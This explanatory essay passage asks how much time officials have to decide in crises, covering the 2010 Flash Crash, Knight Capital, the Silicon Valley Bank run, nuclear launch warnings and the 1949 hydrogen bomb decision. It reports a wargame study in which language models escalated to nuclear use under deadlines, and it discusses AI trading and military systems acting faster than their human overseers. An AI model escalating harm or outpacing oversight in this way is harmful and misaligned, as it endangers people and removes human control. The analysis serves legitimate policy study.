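In a simple model, each 1 per cent fall triggers enough sales to push the price down by another k per cent. If k is below 1, an initial fall of 1 per cent grows to 1/(1 − k) per cent, which is 2 per cent when k is 0.5 and 10 per cent when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until buyers return. Each buyer who withdraws raises k, and a trading halt is meant to give buyers time to come back.

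### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The times below come from its summary, as reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders were already nervous about Greek debt, and by 2:30 p.m. standing offers to buy the contract had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

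| New York time | Event | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion | A program that the group chose |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell contracts they have just bought, and the price falls about 3% | Trading programs |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders trade 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and the price falls another 1.7% | Trading programs |
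| 2:45:28 | Futures trading pauses for five seconds | The exchange's automatic safeguard |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies | Buyers return |
| From about 2:45 | Buyers vanish for some individual shares, a few of which trade at a penny | Firms' systems pause, and staff decide whether to go on |
| About 2:51 | The fund group's program finishes | The program |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal | Buyers return |
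| After the close | Exchanges and the brokers' regulator agree to cancel over 20,000 trades | Officials |

The fund group had set its program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains, the first sales raised the volume, so the program sold faster. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, raised the volume further by passing contracts back and forth. When the same group had earlier sold as many contracts using both people and programs that took account of price, it needed more than five hours.

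The size of the sale doesn't explain the crash by itself. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes afterwards, while prices were rising quickly. It was therefore selling more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall. The main difference was that buyers had come back. (American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, over orders he had placed that day and meant to cancel, but scholars dispute whether these could have caused the crash.)

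Only 4 minutes and 28 seconds passed between the start of the steep fall and the pause. No regulator could have understood the problem and chosen a response in that time. According to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010), the regulators' staffs published a preliminary report twelve days after the crash. The final report took almost five months. But officials did have time for the decision left to them, whether to let the most absurd trades stand. They made it after the market had closed, when waiting another hour would have done little harm.

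Trading firms' own pauses worked less well. When prices moved beyond set limits, many market makers' systems stopped so that staff could check the data and their losses. Some staff feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about and withdrew. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed buyers from a market that was still open, so shares kept falling after futures had begun to recover. A market-wide halt avoids this problem because it stops selling while firms make these checks.

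The timing suggests that the five-second pause helped, though one case cannot prove it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Traders can check within seconds that a price is absurd, but they need much longer to work out how a war or a bank failure affects prices. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes a trial in which exchanges halted trading in an individual share for five minutes after any price move of 10 per cent within five minutes. A permanent system of price limits later replaced these halts.

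### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, staff at the American broker Knight Capital had longer to act but no plan for responding. The firm had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers, but not the eighth. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but the e-mails were not labelled as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to send orders repeatedly without registering that it had already filled them. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 small customer orders, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. These findings come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

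Senior staff saw unusual positions building up as soon as the market opened, so they had most of the 45 minutes to respond. They left the problem mainly to the technology team, which tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. The team removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made them repeat orders too.

The loss was about $10 million a minute, so a ten-minute discussion would have cost about $100 million if the system had stayed connected. Disconnecting the faulty router would have been a good temporary measure. It would have let some customers down, but the router carried only about 1 per cent or a little more of American share trading. The SEC concluded that Knight's staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Acting in the 89 minutes before the market opened would have been even better, because an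 employee who took the e-mails seriously could have prevented the whole loss.

### Market-wide halts and March 2020

American exchanges have three pre-authorised responses to a fall in the S&P 500, measured from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15. Neither of these halts applies from 3:25 p.m., because the market closes at 4:00. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day.

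The 7 per cent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., a second after the opening | Down 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

The index never reached the second threshold, but on three of the four days it closed lower than it was when the halt began. The four halts may have kept trading orderly, but they could not change the news, and they gave traders and officials one hour in total.

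Officials had far more time on nights and weekends. On Sunday 15 March the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, cut interest rates almost to zero and promised to buy at least $700 billion of bonds. Loretta Mester, a member of its rate-setting committee, voted against because she wanted a smaller cut. So even in an emergency, the committee had time to hear and record a dissent. Share prices reached their low on 23 March, when the Fed promised to buy as many bonds as necessary.

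Halts can also make selling more urgent. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a fall of 5 per cent and a halt for the rest of the day after a fall of 7 per cent. The thresholds were so close that traders had reason to sell before the market shut. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

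Bank runs have no circuit breaker, so officials have to decide what to do. Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors, and most of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit on government insurance. It also owned bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose. In March 2023 its customers tried to withdraw more than four-fifths of its deposits in two days.

| Date | Event | Who decided |
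|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 March | The bank reports a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and says it will raise $2.25 billion | The bank's leaders |
| Thursday 9 March | Customers withdraw $42 billion | Customers |
| Friday 10 March | Customers ask for another $100 billion, and regulators close the bank | California's regulator, with the federal deposit insurer taking over |
| Sunday 12 March | The government promises to protect all deposits and offers other banks emergency loans | The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer |
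| Monday 13 March | Customers regain access to their money | |

Washington Mutual, the largest American bank to fail in 2008, lost about $17 billion in deposits over ten days. Silicon Valley Bank lost two and a half times as much in one day. Its customers knew one another, shared their fears by phone and online, and could move money from an app.

Regulators knew by Thursday evening that the bank was in serious trouble, which gave them one night to act before Friday's withdrawal requests made it impossible to keep the bank open. Officials had a little over two days for the larger decision of whether to protect deposits above the insured limit, because they wanted an answer before Asian markets opened on Sunday evening, New York time, and American banks opened on Monday. On Friday the deposit insurer had promised full, immediate protection only to insured depositors, but by Sunday evening the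 government had extended it to all depositors.

American law allowed the rescue only if two-thirds of the deposit insurer's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board recommended it and the treasury secretary consulted the president. Both boards voted unanimously, so we can't tell from the votes how hard anyone had argued against it. In Britain, the Bank of England said on Friday evening that it intended to put the bank's British arm into insolvency. By Monday morning it and the government had arranged a sale to HSBC for £1. In both countries, a weekend was long enough for officials to change course.

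They could have had much longer. Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed, and the bank had set aside little of the collateral it would have needed to borrow quickly from the Fed. As with OpenAI's early warnings, people who knew of a weakness had months to press for a remedy before others were left with hours to handle the crisis.

### Could AI shorten a financial crisis to minutes?

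The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could do so. The current version of their argument is in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides (Danielsson, 2026). Financial firms try to maximise profit on perhaps 999 days in 1,000, and on the remaining day they try to survive. When a shock comes, each firm can stay and absorb it, or run by selling assets and withdrawing loans. If others are going to run, a firm loses less by running first. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse, one of the slowest, lost $5.5 billion.

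AI could speed up a market cascade because it can analyse a shock and act on it within seconds. Firms that use the same few models are likely to detect the same danger at the same time, and each firm's system can treat another's sale as a warning even if the systems never communicate. An AI system may also learn that central banks respond at human speed, and if it predicts that help will arrive too late, it has more reason to sell. Danielsson therefore expects crises that once took days or weeks to take minutes or hours. He also allows that if the systems judge a shock to be bearable, they may buy when frightened people would have sold, and the crisis may never start.

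The mechanism is plausible, but Danielsson's estimate of minutes is conjecture. He infers it from how firms behave and how fast software works, and has no recorded AI-driven crisis to measure. In his timetable, traders react within seconds and lenders withdraw within minutes to hours, but demands for extra collateral take hours to days. Banks could also slow a cascade by limiting what their systems may sell or withdraw without approval. Ministers would probably have less time than in 2023, though it is hard to say how much less.

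Preparation could give officials time to consult. In an invented example, companies' AI systems start to withdraw $10 billion an hour at 10:00 from a bank with $30 billion in cash. The bank's regulator learns of this at 11:00, two hours before the cash runs out, but consulting two boards and the finance minister would take six hours. If the bank has already pledged enough collateral to borrow $60 billion from the central bank, the loan adds six hours, and the consultation ends two hours before the money runs out. If the bank has pledged nothing, the regulator has time for only a few phone calls before deciding. Danielsson and Uthemann have proposed central bank lending that starts automatically under preset conditions. Officials and their critics could debate those conditions beforehand.

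AI could also weaken the advice ministers receive. Danielsson warns that supervisors will probably use the same models as the firms they supervise, and so miss the same risks. A minister who consulted three agencies might then get the same model's output three times and mistake it for independent agreement. At least one adviser should therefore use different data or a different model.

### What officials say, and what has happened so far

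In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and amplify a shock. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) covers a June report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. The report said that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify risks, and it "strongly" encouraged firms' boards to consider safeguards. But according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), financial firms were mainly using such systems for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. These uses are unlikely to start a market crash. The FSB has now settled on 12 sound practices for firms that adopt AI.

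Regulators' most immediate worry is cyber risk, not the speed of trading, according to a letter to G20 finance ministers from Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, which the FSB (2026) announced on 31 August. Bailey also warns that borrowing and optimism about AI companies could deepen a fall in share prices. Both dangers could arrive together. Danielsson points out that if payment systems were attacked during a crisis, officials would already be in emergency meetings about failing banks, so they would have less time to respond and more trouble reaching the people they needed to hear from.

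None of the main cases above depended on AI in the modern sense. The Flash Crash and Knight's loss involved programs that followed fixed rules, and Silicon Valley Bank's customers decided for themselves to withdraw their money. Nvidia's 17 per cent fall on one day in January 2025 was a reaction to news about AI, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model. The clearest case of AI helping to move a market was very small. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread online, and the S&P 500 fell about 0.3 per cent for a few minutes. Trading firms do use machine learning, so it may have contributed to other falls without anyone noticing. But the case for crises lasting minutes still rests on theory and the record of older automation.

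### When the market never closes

Trading halts and weekends give officials time only if sellers have nowhere else to sell. On Friday 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened China with new tariffs, and after American stock markets had closed he announced that the rate would be 100 per cent. Cryptocurrencies trade at all hours with no market-wide halt, and within a day exchanges had forcibly closed about $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money. The stock markets did not reopen until Monday. By then Trump had softened his tone, and the S&P 500 rose by about 1.5 per cent that day.

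Shares may gradually lose some of this protection. American exchanges have been planning to trade overnight on weekdays, and the market-wide halts described above do not apply during those hours, although futures have their own price limits. According to Markets Media, the SEC has also issued an exemption that lets new venues trade tokenised shares, which are digital tokens representing ordinary shares. If these venues stay open while the main exchanges are halted, frightened owners can sell there, and the falling token price may start a new round of selling when the exchanges reopen. To prevent this, a halt would need to cover every venue where the asset trades.

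Bank deposits are harder to protect, because a halt to withdrawals would stop people from paying wages and rent. Four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve opened FedNow, an instant payment system that also works at weekends. Limits on the size of each payment slow large withdrawals, and regulators could agree beforehand on tighter limits for a bank in trouble. If they don't, officials handling the next run may have to settle their disagreements while withdrawals continue over the weekend.

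## Could AI leave leaders only minutes in a military crisis?

A warning of nuclear attack is the clearest case of a crisis that leaves a leader only minutes. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, whereas regulators in a financial crisis can stop share trading or close a bank for the weekend. Leaders faced this time limit decades before anyone proposed adding modern AI to the warning system.

Missiles from the far side of the world reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines stationed closer take about 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The table covers an attack with land-based missiles.

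| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The attacker fires |
| About 1 | An American satellite detects the heat of the engines |
| From then on | Warning crews judge whether the attack is real, and commanders brief the president |
| Less than 10 minutes in all | The president takes in the information, reviews the options and decides |
| 28 | Last moment to begin firing American land-based missiles |
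| 30 | The first warheads land |

The one-minute detection lag comes from a timeline by Global Zero (2020), which campaigns against nuclear weapons. The 28-minute limit follows from launch times published by NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats. According to NTI, crews need two minutes to launch land-based missiles and 12 to launch those on submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts' estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes. The other steps take up the rest of the half hour. In a submarine attack, all the steps would have to fit into about 13 minutes, so the president might have almost no time.

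Ten minutes is enough for one conference call. The president can question the people on the line but has no time to find others who might doubt the warning. Nobody on the call can block a launch order. NTI explains that the president can decide without anyone else's agreement, and that nobody can cancel the order afterwards if the alarm proves false.

The ten-minute deadline applies to *launch under attack*, the option to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them in their silos. A president who gives up that option has much longer to decide and can still retaliate without the silo missiles. The Congressional Research Service (2021) points out that the president could delay the response because bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and missiles on submarines might survive an attack. Sending up the bombers doesn't commit the president to a strike, since they can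 turn back. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that no rule requires a president to launch on a warning.

The main argument against waiting is that the first warheads might kill the president or cut the links to the submarines. An enemy who expected this might be more tempted to attack. Officials have disputed the point for decades. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts that the physicist Richard Garwin thought launching on warning could strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official, condemned it. It also quotes George W. Bush, who as a presidential candidate in 2000 called the capability for a quick launch an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation". Congress later ordered a study of ways to give the president more time, which Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*. The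 time to decide is short partly because successive governments have chosen to keep the option of launching on warning.

### Three false alarms

| Date | Cause | Who checked, and how | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Exercise data in a live American warning computer | Warning staff looked directly at satellite and radar data | About 6 minutes |
| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight reflecting off clouds into a Soviet satellite's sensors | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, weighed the alarm against other evidence | About 5 minutes |
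| 25 January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket | Russian officers tracked its course | About 8 minutes |

In 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a large Soviet attack. Staff dismissed the alarm because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, but fighter aircraft had already taken off. During either that false alarm or another in June 1980, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a night-time call reporting 220 Soviet missiles, according to his aide Robert Gates. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. He was about a minute from phoning Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed nothing.

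Petrov's computers reported one American missile and then four more. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He told his superiors the alarm was false, though he could not yet be sure. The rocket launched from Norway in 1995 looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached them. President Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase and spoke to his military chiefs while officers followed the rocket, which turned out to be heading away from Russia. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin came close to ordering anything.

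People found the right answer within ten minutes each time, usually by consulting a separate source of evidence. (Had they been wrong, of course, there might be nobody to compile the table.) A calculation with invented figures shows why a separate source matters so much. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and that a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When it sounds, the probability that the attack is real is

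0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.0001),

or about 1 per cent. If another sensor with the same error rate also reports an attack, and nothing could have fooled both at once, the probability rises to about 99 per cent. During a war scare like that of 1983 a real attack is more likely, and a single alarm is harder to dismiss.

### How AI could take time away

AI would shorten the president's decision time most if it helped an enemy find submarines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare among several risks, but argues that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the forces that can retaliate after an attack. If submarines became easy to find, a president could no longer count on them to retaliate and would have more reason to fire the silo missiles before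 enemy warheads hit. There is no public evidence that any navy can use AI to track an opponent's whole submarine fleet.

AI can also speed up attacks with ordinary weapons. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, discuss press investigations of Israel's use of AI to identify targets in Gaza. An anonymous source said one system had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another source, describing a system that marked individuals, said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing. The Israeli military disputes this account and says its analysts check targets independently.

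Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two reasons for haste. One is a physical limit, such as a missile's flight time, that decision-makers cannot change. The other is an *imposed deadline*, which people set and could relax. If the reports are accurate, the officers in Gaza faced an imposed deadline, because their superiors judged them by the number of targets they approved.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies military technology, describes a more dramatic possibility, a "flash war", which he compares to the Flash Crash of 2010. In this scenario, two rival militaries deploy systems that react to each other without waiting for a person. Neither side shows the other its software, so nobody can test how the systems will behave together. One system misreads a manoeuvre and fires, the other responds, and the fighting spreads before commanders understand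 how it began. Nobody could halt both militaries the way the futures exchange paused trading for everyone in 2010.

No flash war has occurred, as far as anyone knows, and several things would slow one down. Ships and aircraft need time to travel, ammunition runs out, and a government can forbid its machines to attack anything beyond the immediate threat. It can also program them to stop after one exchange until a person renews their permission. That would delay escalation, but it could lead to heavy losses if the enemy kept firing. The danger is greater in computer networks, where nothing has to travel far, and in missile defence, where a delay of seconds may mean losing a ship.

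Keeping a person in charge of such a system doesn't guarantee a considered choice. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. The operators had authority to hold fire, but British investigators found that they had about one minute to decide, which left little time to check whether the target was a missile.

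Even militaries that dislike these arrangements may adopt them for fear of being slower than the enemy. In an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institute, Junichi Fukuda (2020) argues that whichever side observes, decides and acts faster will have an overwhelming advantage. If commanders believe this, each side's automation gives the other a reason to automate. But speed mainly helps in fighting a battle, and a head of government deciding whether to enter a war gains little from responding to a blockade within seconds.

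### How AI could give time back, and why it might not

AI might recognise preparations for an attack before launch, or tell a satellite's false signal from a missile sooner than a human crew could. Either would give the president more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would save much time overall in nuclear warning. Even a very accurate system may occasionally be wrong, sometimes in ways that no person would be, and officials often can't see how it reached its answer. With so much at stake, they would have to check that answer. If AI saved three minutes of analysis and the check took four, the president would have a minute less than before.

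Checking a warning would be harder still if one AI system merged satellite and radar data into a single assessment. In 1979, staff could see that their computer's warning conflicted with their sensor data. An officer who received only "attack, 98 per cent confidence" might not know that the sources conflicted. An AI system designed to point out such conflicts could save time.

In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) look at a slower crisis, an invented Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They gathered experts on technology and Asia to discuss it for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. When offered a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options and predicted their consequences, the experts wanted to know how it worked before relying on it. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room, so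 the assistant gave them one more source of advice to question.

AI that leaders aren't using themselves could also take up their time. The group considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would have to find out whether it was real while the public demanded action, and the demands might continue even after officials had disproved it. They would also have to consider whether a person or a machine had chosen China's latest move. Chivvis and Kavanagh also cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which participants were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans if the weapon had used AI than if only a human had operated it.

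Some of the delay would be worthwhile. Chivvis and Kavanagh think an AI assistant could challenge the leader's preferred plan or raise options that a hurried group had missed. But it could also discourage dissent. One expert compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and people short of time may hesitate to contradict such an authority. If the assistant supported the leader's plan, a dissenter would have to argue against both.

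The study records a discussion and did not time decisions, so it can't show whether AI would speed them up or slow them down overall. In a blockade, which lasts for days, an hour spent questioning an AI assistant would do little harm, but a missile warning would not leave leaders an hour. Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend that officials train with these systems before a crisis, which would get much of the questioning done early.

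### Wargames with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame between heavily automated forces that set China against the United States and its allies in East Asia. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article recounts the moves. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which puzzled the Americans and achieved nothing. China then turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew.

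One of RAND's findings was that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Fukuda gives more weight to other causes. The Americans could not tell what the one-ship blockade meant, and players found it easier to destroy a machine than a crewed vessel. Japan and the United States sank the submarine only after a series of provocations, once they had decided that China's conduct was unacceptable. If Fukuda's account is right, the game is better evidence that automation causes misunderstanding than that it leaves people no time. It was also a single exploratory game, and other players might have chosen differently.

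*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a more controlled test. In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy, and they generally tried to combine diplomatic, economic and other tools in every case. The trial studied uncertainty about a rival's AI, but it did not test what people do when machines act faster than they can follow.

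### Language models facing a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games, with no human players. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450. He gave the models descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

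Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had an earlier deadline.

| Result | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, games won | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2, median of its highest action | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2, share of games in which it reached 450 | 17% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, games won | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, games won | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| Average length of all games | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |

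The wins exclude games that a model played against itself. GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but without one it was cautious and lost every game against another model. In one game it mostly held back for 18 turns, then chose a set of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident rule, which occasionally replaced a move with a more severe one, turned these strikes into all-out war and also caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once. Claude often threatened all-out war but never started it, and it escalated about as far with a deadline as without.

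Payne counted his deadlines in turns, and the models went through the same steps of reflection and prediction on every turn. The deadlines therefore did not hurry the models, and his results don't show that hurrying an AI model makes it reckless. Instead, the deadlines meant that a losing position would soon become final. Payne also acknowledges that he can't fully isolate the deadlines' effect, because they belonged to particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival. A cleaner test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline, many more times.

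The rules of Payne's game may explain some of the violence. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and no model ever chose any of the eight concession options. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let their AI players describe moves in their own words and set their own goals. The players avoided war in two versions of a border crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't say whether the goal, the free choice of moves or something else explains the difference from Payne's results.

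Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Models learn from published strategic writing, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. They also argue that such games provide data about language models, not human leaders. A president fears for real people, has advisers who may object or resign, and can refuse to treat the situation as a contest with a final turn. The games can't show how long a cabinet would argue or whether it would believe a warning. They also can't predict how newer models would behave, and the companies have since replaced all three models Payne tested.

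They are more useful for anyone who plans to take advice from a model. During one deadline game, GPT-5.2 wrote that "time pressure risk[s] biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations", but it still used nuclear weapons in that game. Payne concludes that developers should test a model's safety under different time limits as well as in different scenarios. In a crisis, a leader's staff could similarly ask the model the same question twice, once with the deadline and once without. If the advice changes, a human adviser should ask whether the deadline is real before anybody acts on the advice.

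### Human control of nuclear weapons

Four nuclear powers have endorsed the principle that people should decide on nuclear use, but no treaty requires it. The United States, Britain and France each committed to this in 2022, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and several nuclear powers voted against it.

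Amoroso and colleagues find that the major nuclear powers are converging on leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans, but have not ruled out using AI to detect launches, spot preparations or select responses. A president could therefore comply with the Biden–Xi statement by approving a strike in the last 30 seconds, after AI had identified the attack and recommended the response. The American commitment of 2022 goes further, because it keeps a human involved in actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out. That should cover the warning of an attack, but the commitment sets no minimum time for anyone to question the AI's output.

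As written, these commitments do more to preserve the president's authority to decide than the time to do so. Amoroso and colleagues propose a treaty or, failing that, rules in national doctrine and military manuals, along with clear lines of responsibility and training against excessive trust in machines. To protect that time directly, a government could require two independent kinds of sensor to agree before officials treat a warning as an attack, and could let people see the data from each. It could also plan to retaliate only after impact. Rivals would struggle to verify either rule, but a government that fears its own false alarms benefits from following both whether or not its rivals do. It could test the rules by feeding a false warning into an exercise and timing how long officials spend trying to disprove it.

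## How soon must a government answer a rival's AI breakthrough?

A government that learns of a rival's technical breakthrough usually has months to respond, because the rival still has to turn the discovery into something it can use. But fear of falling behind starts at once and can lead the government to make a decision long before the rival gains any advantage. In the closest historical case, the US government argued for about four months over how to respond to the first Soviet atomic bomb, then decided in a seven-minute meeting.

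### The Soviet atomic test and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years before American analysts had expected. CIA estimates had given mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as a possibility, according to the National Security Archive. An American aircraft detected radiation from the test five days afterward, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Explosion in the USSR*. The CIA director gave President Truman the first signs of the test in a report of 9 September, extracts of which Foreign Policy has published. Truman told the public two weeks later (*Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R*, 1949), partly to pre-empt any boasting from Moscow, according to History News Network.

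Some scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse atoms of deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Adding deuterium makes the explosion larger, and the only limit is what an aircraft or ship can carry. Truman apparently first heard of the idea in early October, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

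| Date | Event | Time since the Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests an atomic bomb | 0 |
| 3 September | An American aircraft detects radiation | 5 days |
| 9 September | The CIA director reports to Truman | 11 days |
| 23 September | Truman announces the test | 25 days |
| 30 October | Scientific advisers oppose an all-out hydrogen bomb programme | 62 days |
| 9 November | The Atomic Energy Commission advises Truman, by three votes to two, against building the bomb | 72 days |
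| 31 January 1950 | Truman decides to go ahead | 155 days |
| Early March 1950 | Truman secretly orders an all-out effort | About 6 months |
| 1 November 1952 | The United States tests a hydrogen bomb | 3 years 2 months |

The scientific advisers were the General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The committee took only two days to question diplomats, intelligence staff and senior officers and write its objections, which appear in *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (Oppenheimer, 1949). All eight members present thought it would be wrong to commit to an all-out effort at that moment. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon outright, because it could hardly be used without killing vast numbers of civilians. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi,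 wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

These advisers did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they asked for more atomic bombs suited to the battlefield and for a study of how to produce more bomb material. They argued that if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its large stock of atomic bombs.

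The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, was split in its memorandum to Truman, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs* (Lilienthal, 1949). The chairman, David Lilienthal, and two colleagues advised against the bomb. The other two commissioners, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. None of the five recommended an immediate start at full speed in the memorandum, but on 25 November Strauss wrote to Truman urging him to proceed with the bomb as fast as possible.

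### Heard, then overruled

Truman heard the objections before he decided. The commission sent him the advisers' views in a memorandum almost twelve weeks before the decision, and he appointed Lilienthal to a three-man advisory committee with Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. Oppenheimer's committee reconsidered the question in early December, and none of its members wanted to change their views.

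But they did not get an equal hearing. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy and wanted a crash programme, read the commission's report aloud to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and added his own comments. The Joint Chiefs then wrote a paper favouring the bomb. According to the historian Patrick Coffey, in *Building the hydrogen bomb*, Johnson sent this paper straight to Truman, bypassing Lilienthal and Acheson. Lilienthal had no chance to answer it before it reached the president. When the three men met Truman on 31 January, he had already made up his mind and asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?" The meeting lasted seven minutes by Lilienthal's timing.

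The crisis left more time for argument than that meeting alone suggests. Truman had announced the Soviet test 130 days earlier and had held the written objections for 83 days. But he may never have been open to persuasion. History Today quotes his complaint that the military was "blitzing" him but says he had little doubt about what he would have to decide. A long review does not much help an adviser who objects if the leader settled the question at the start.

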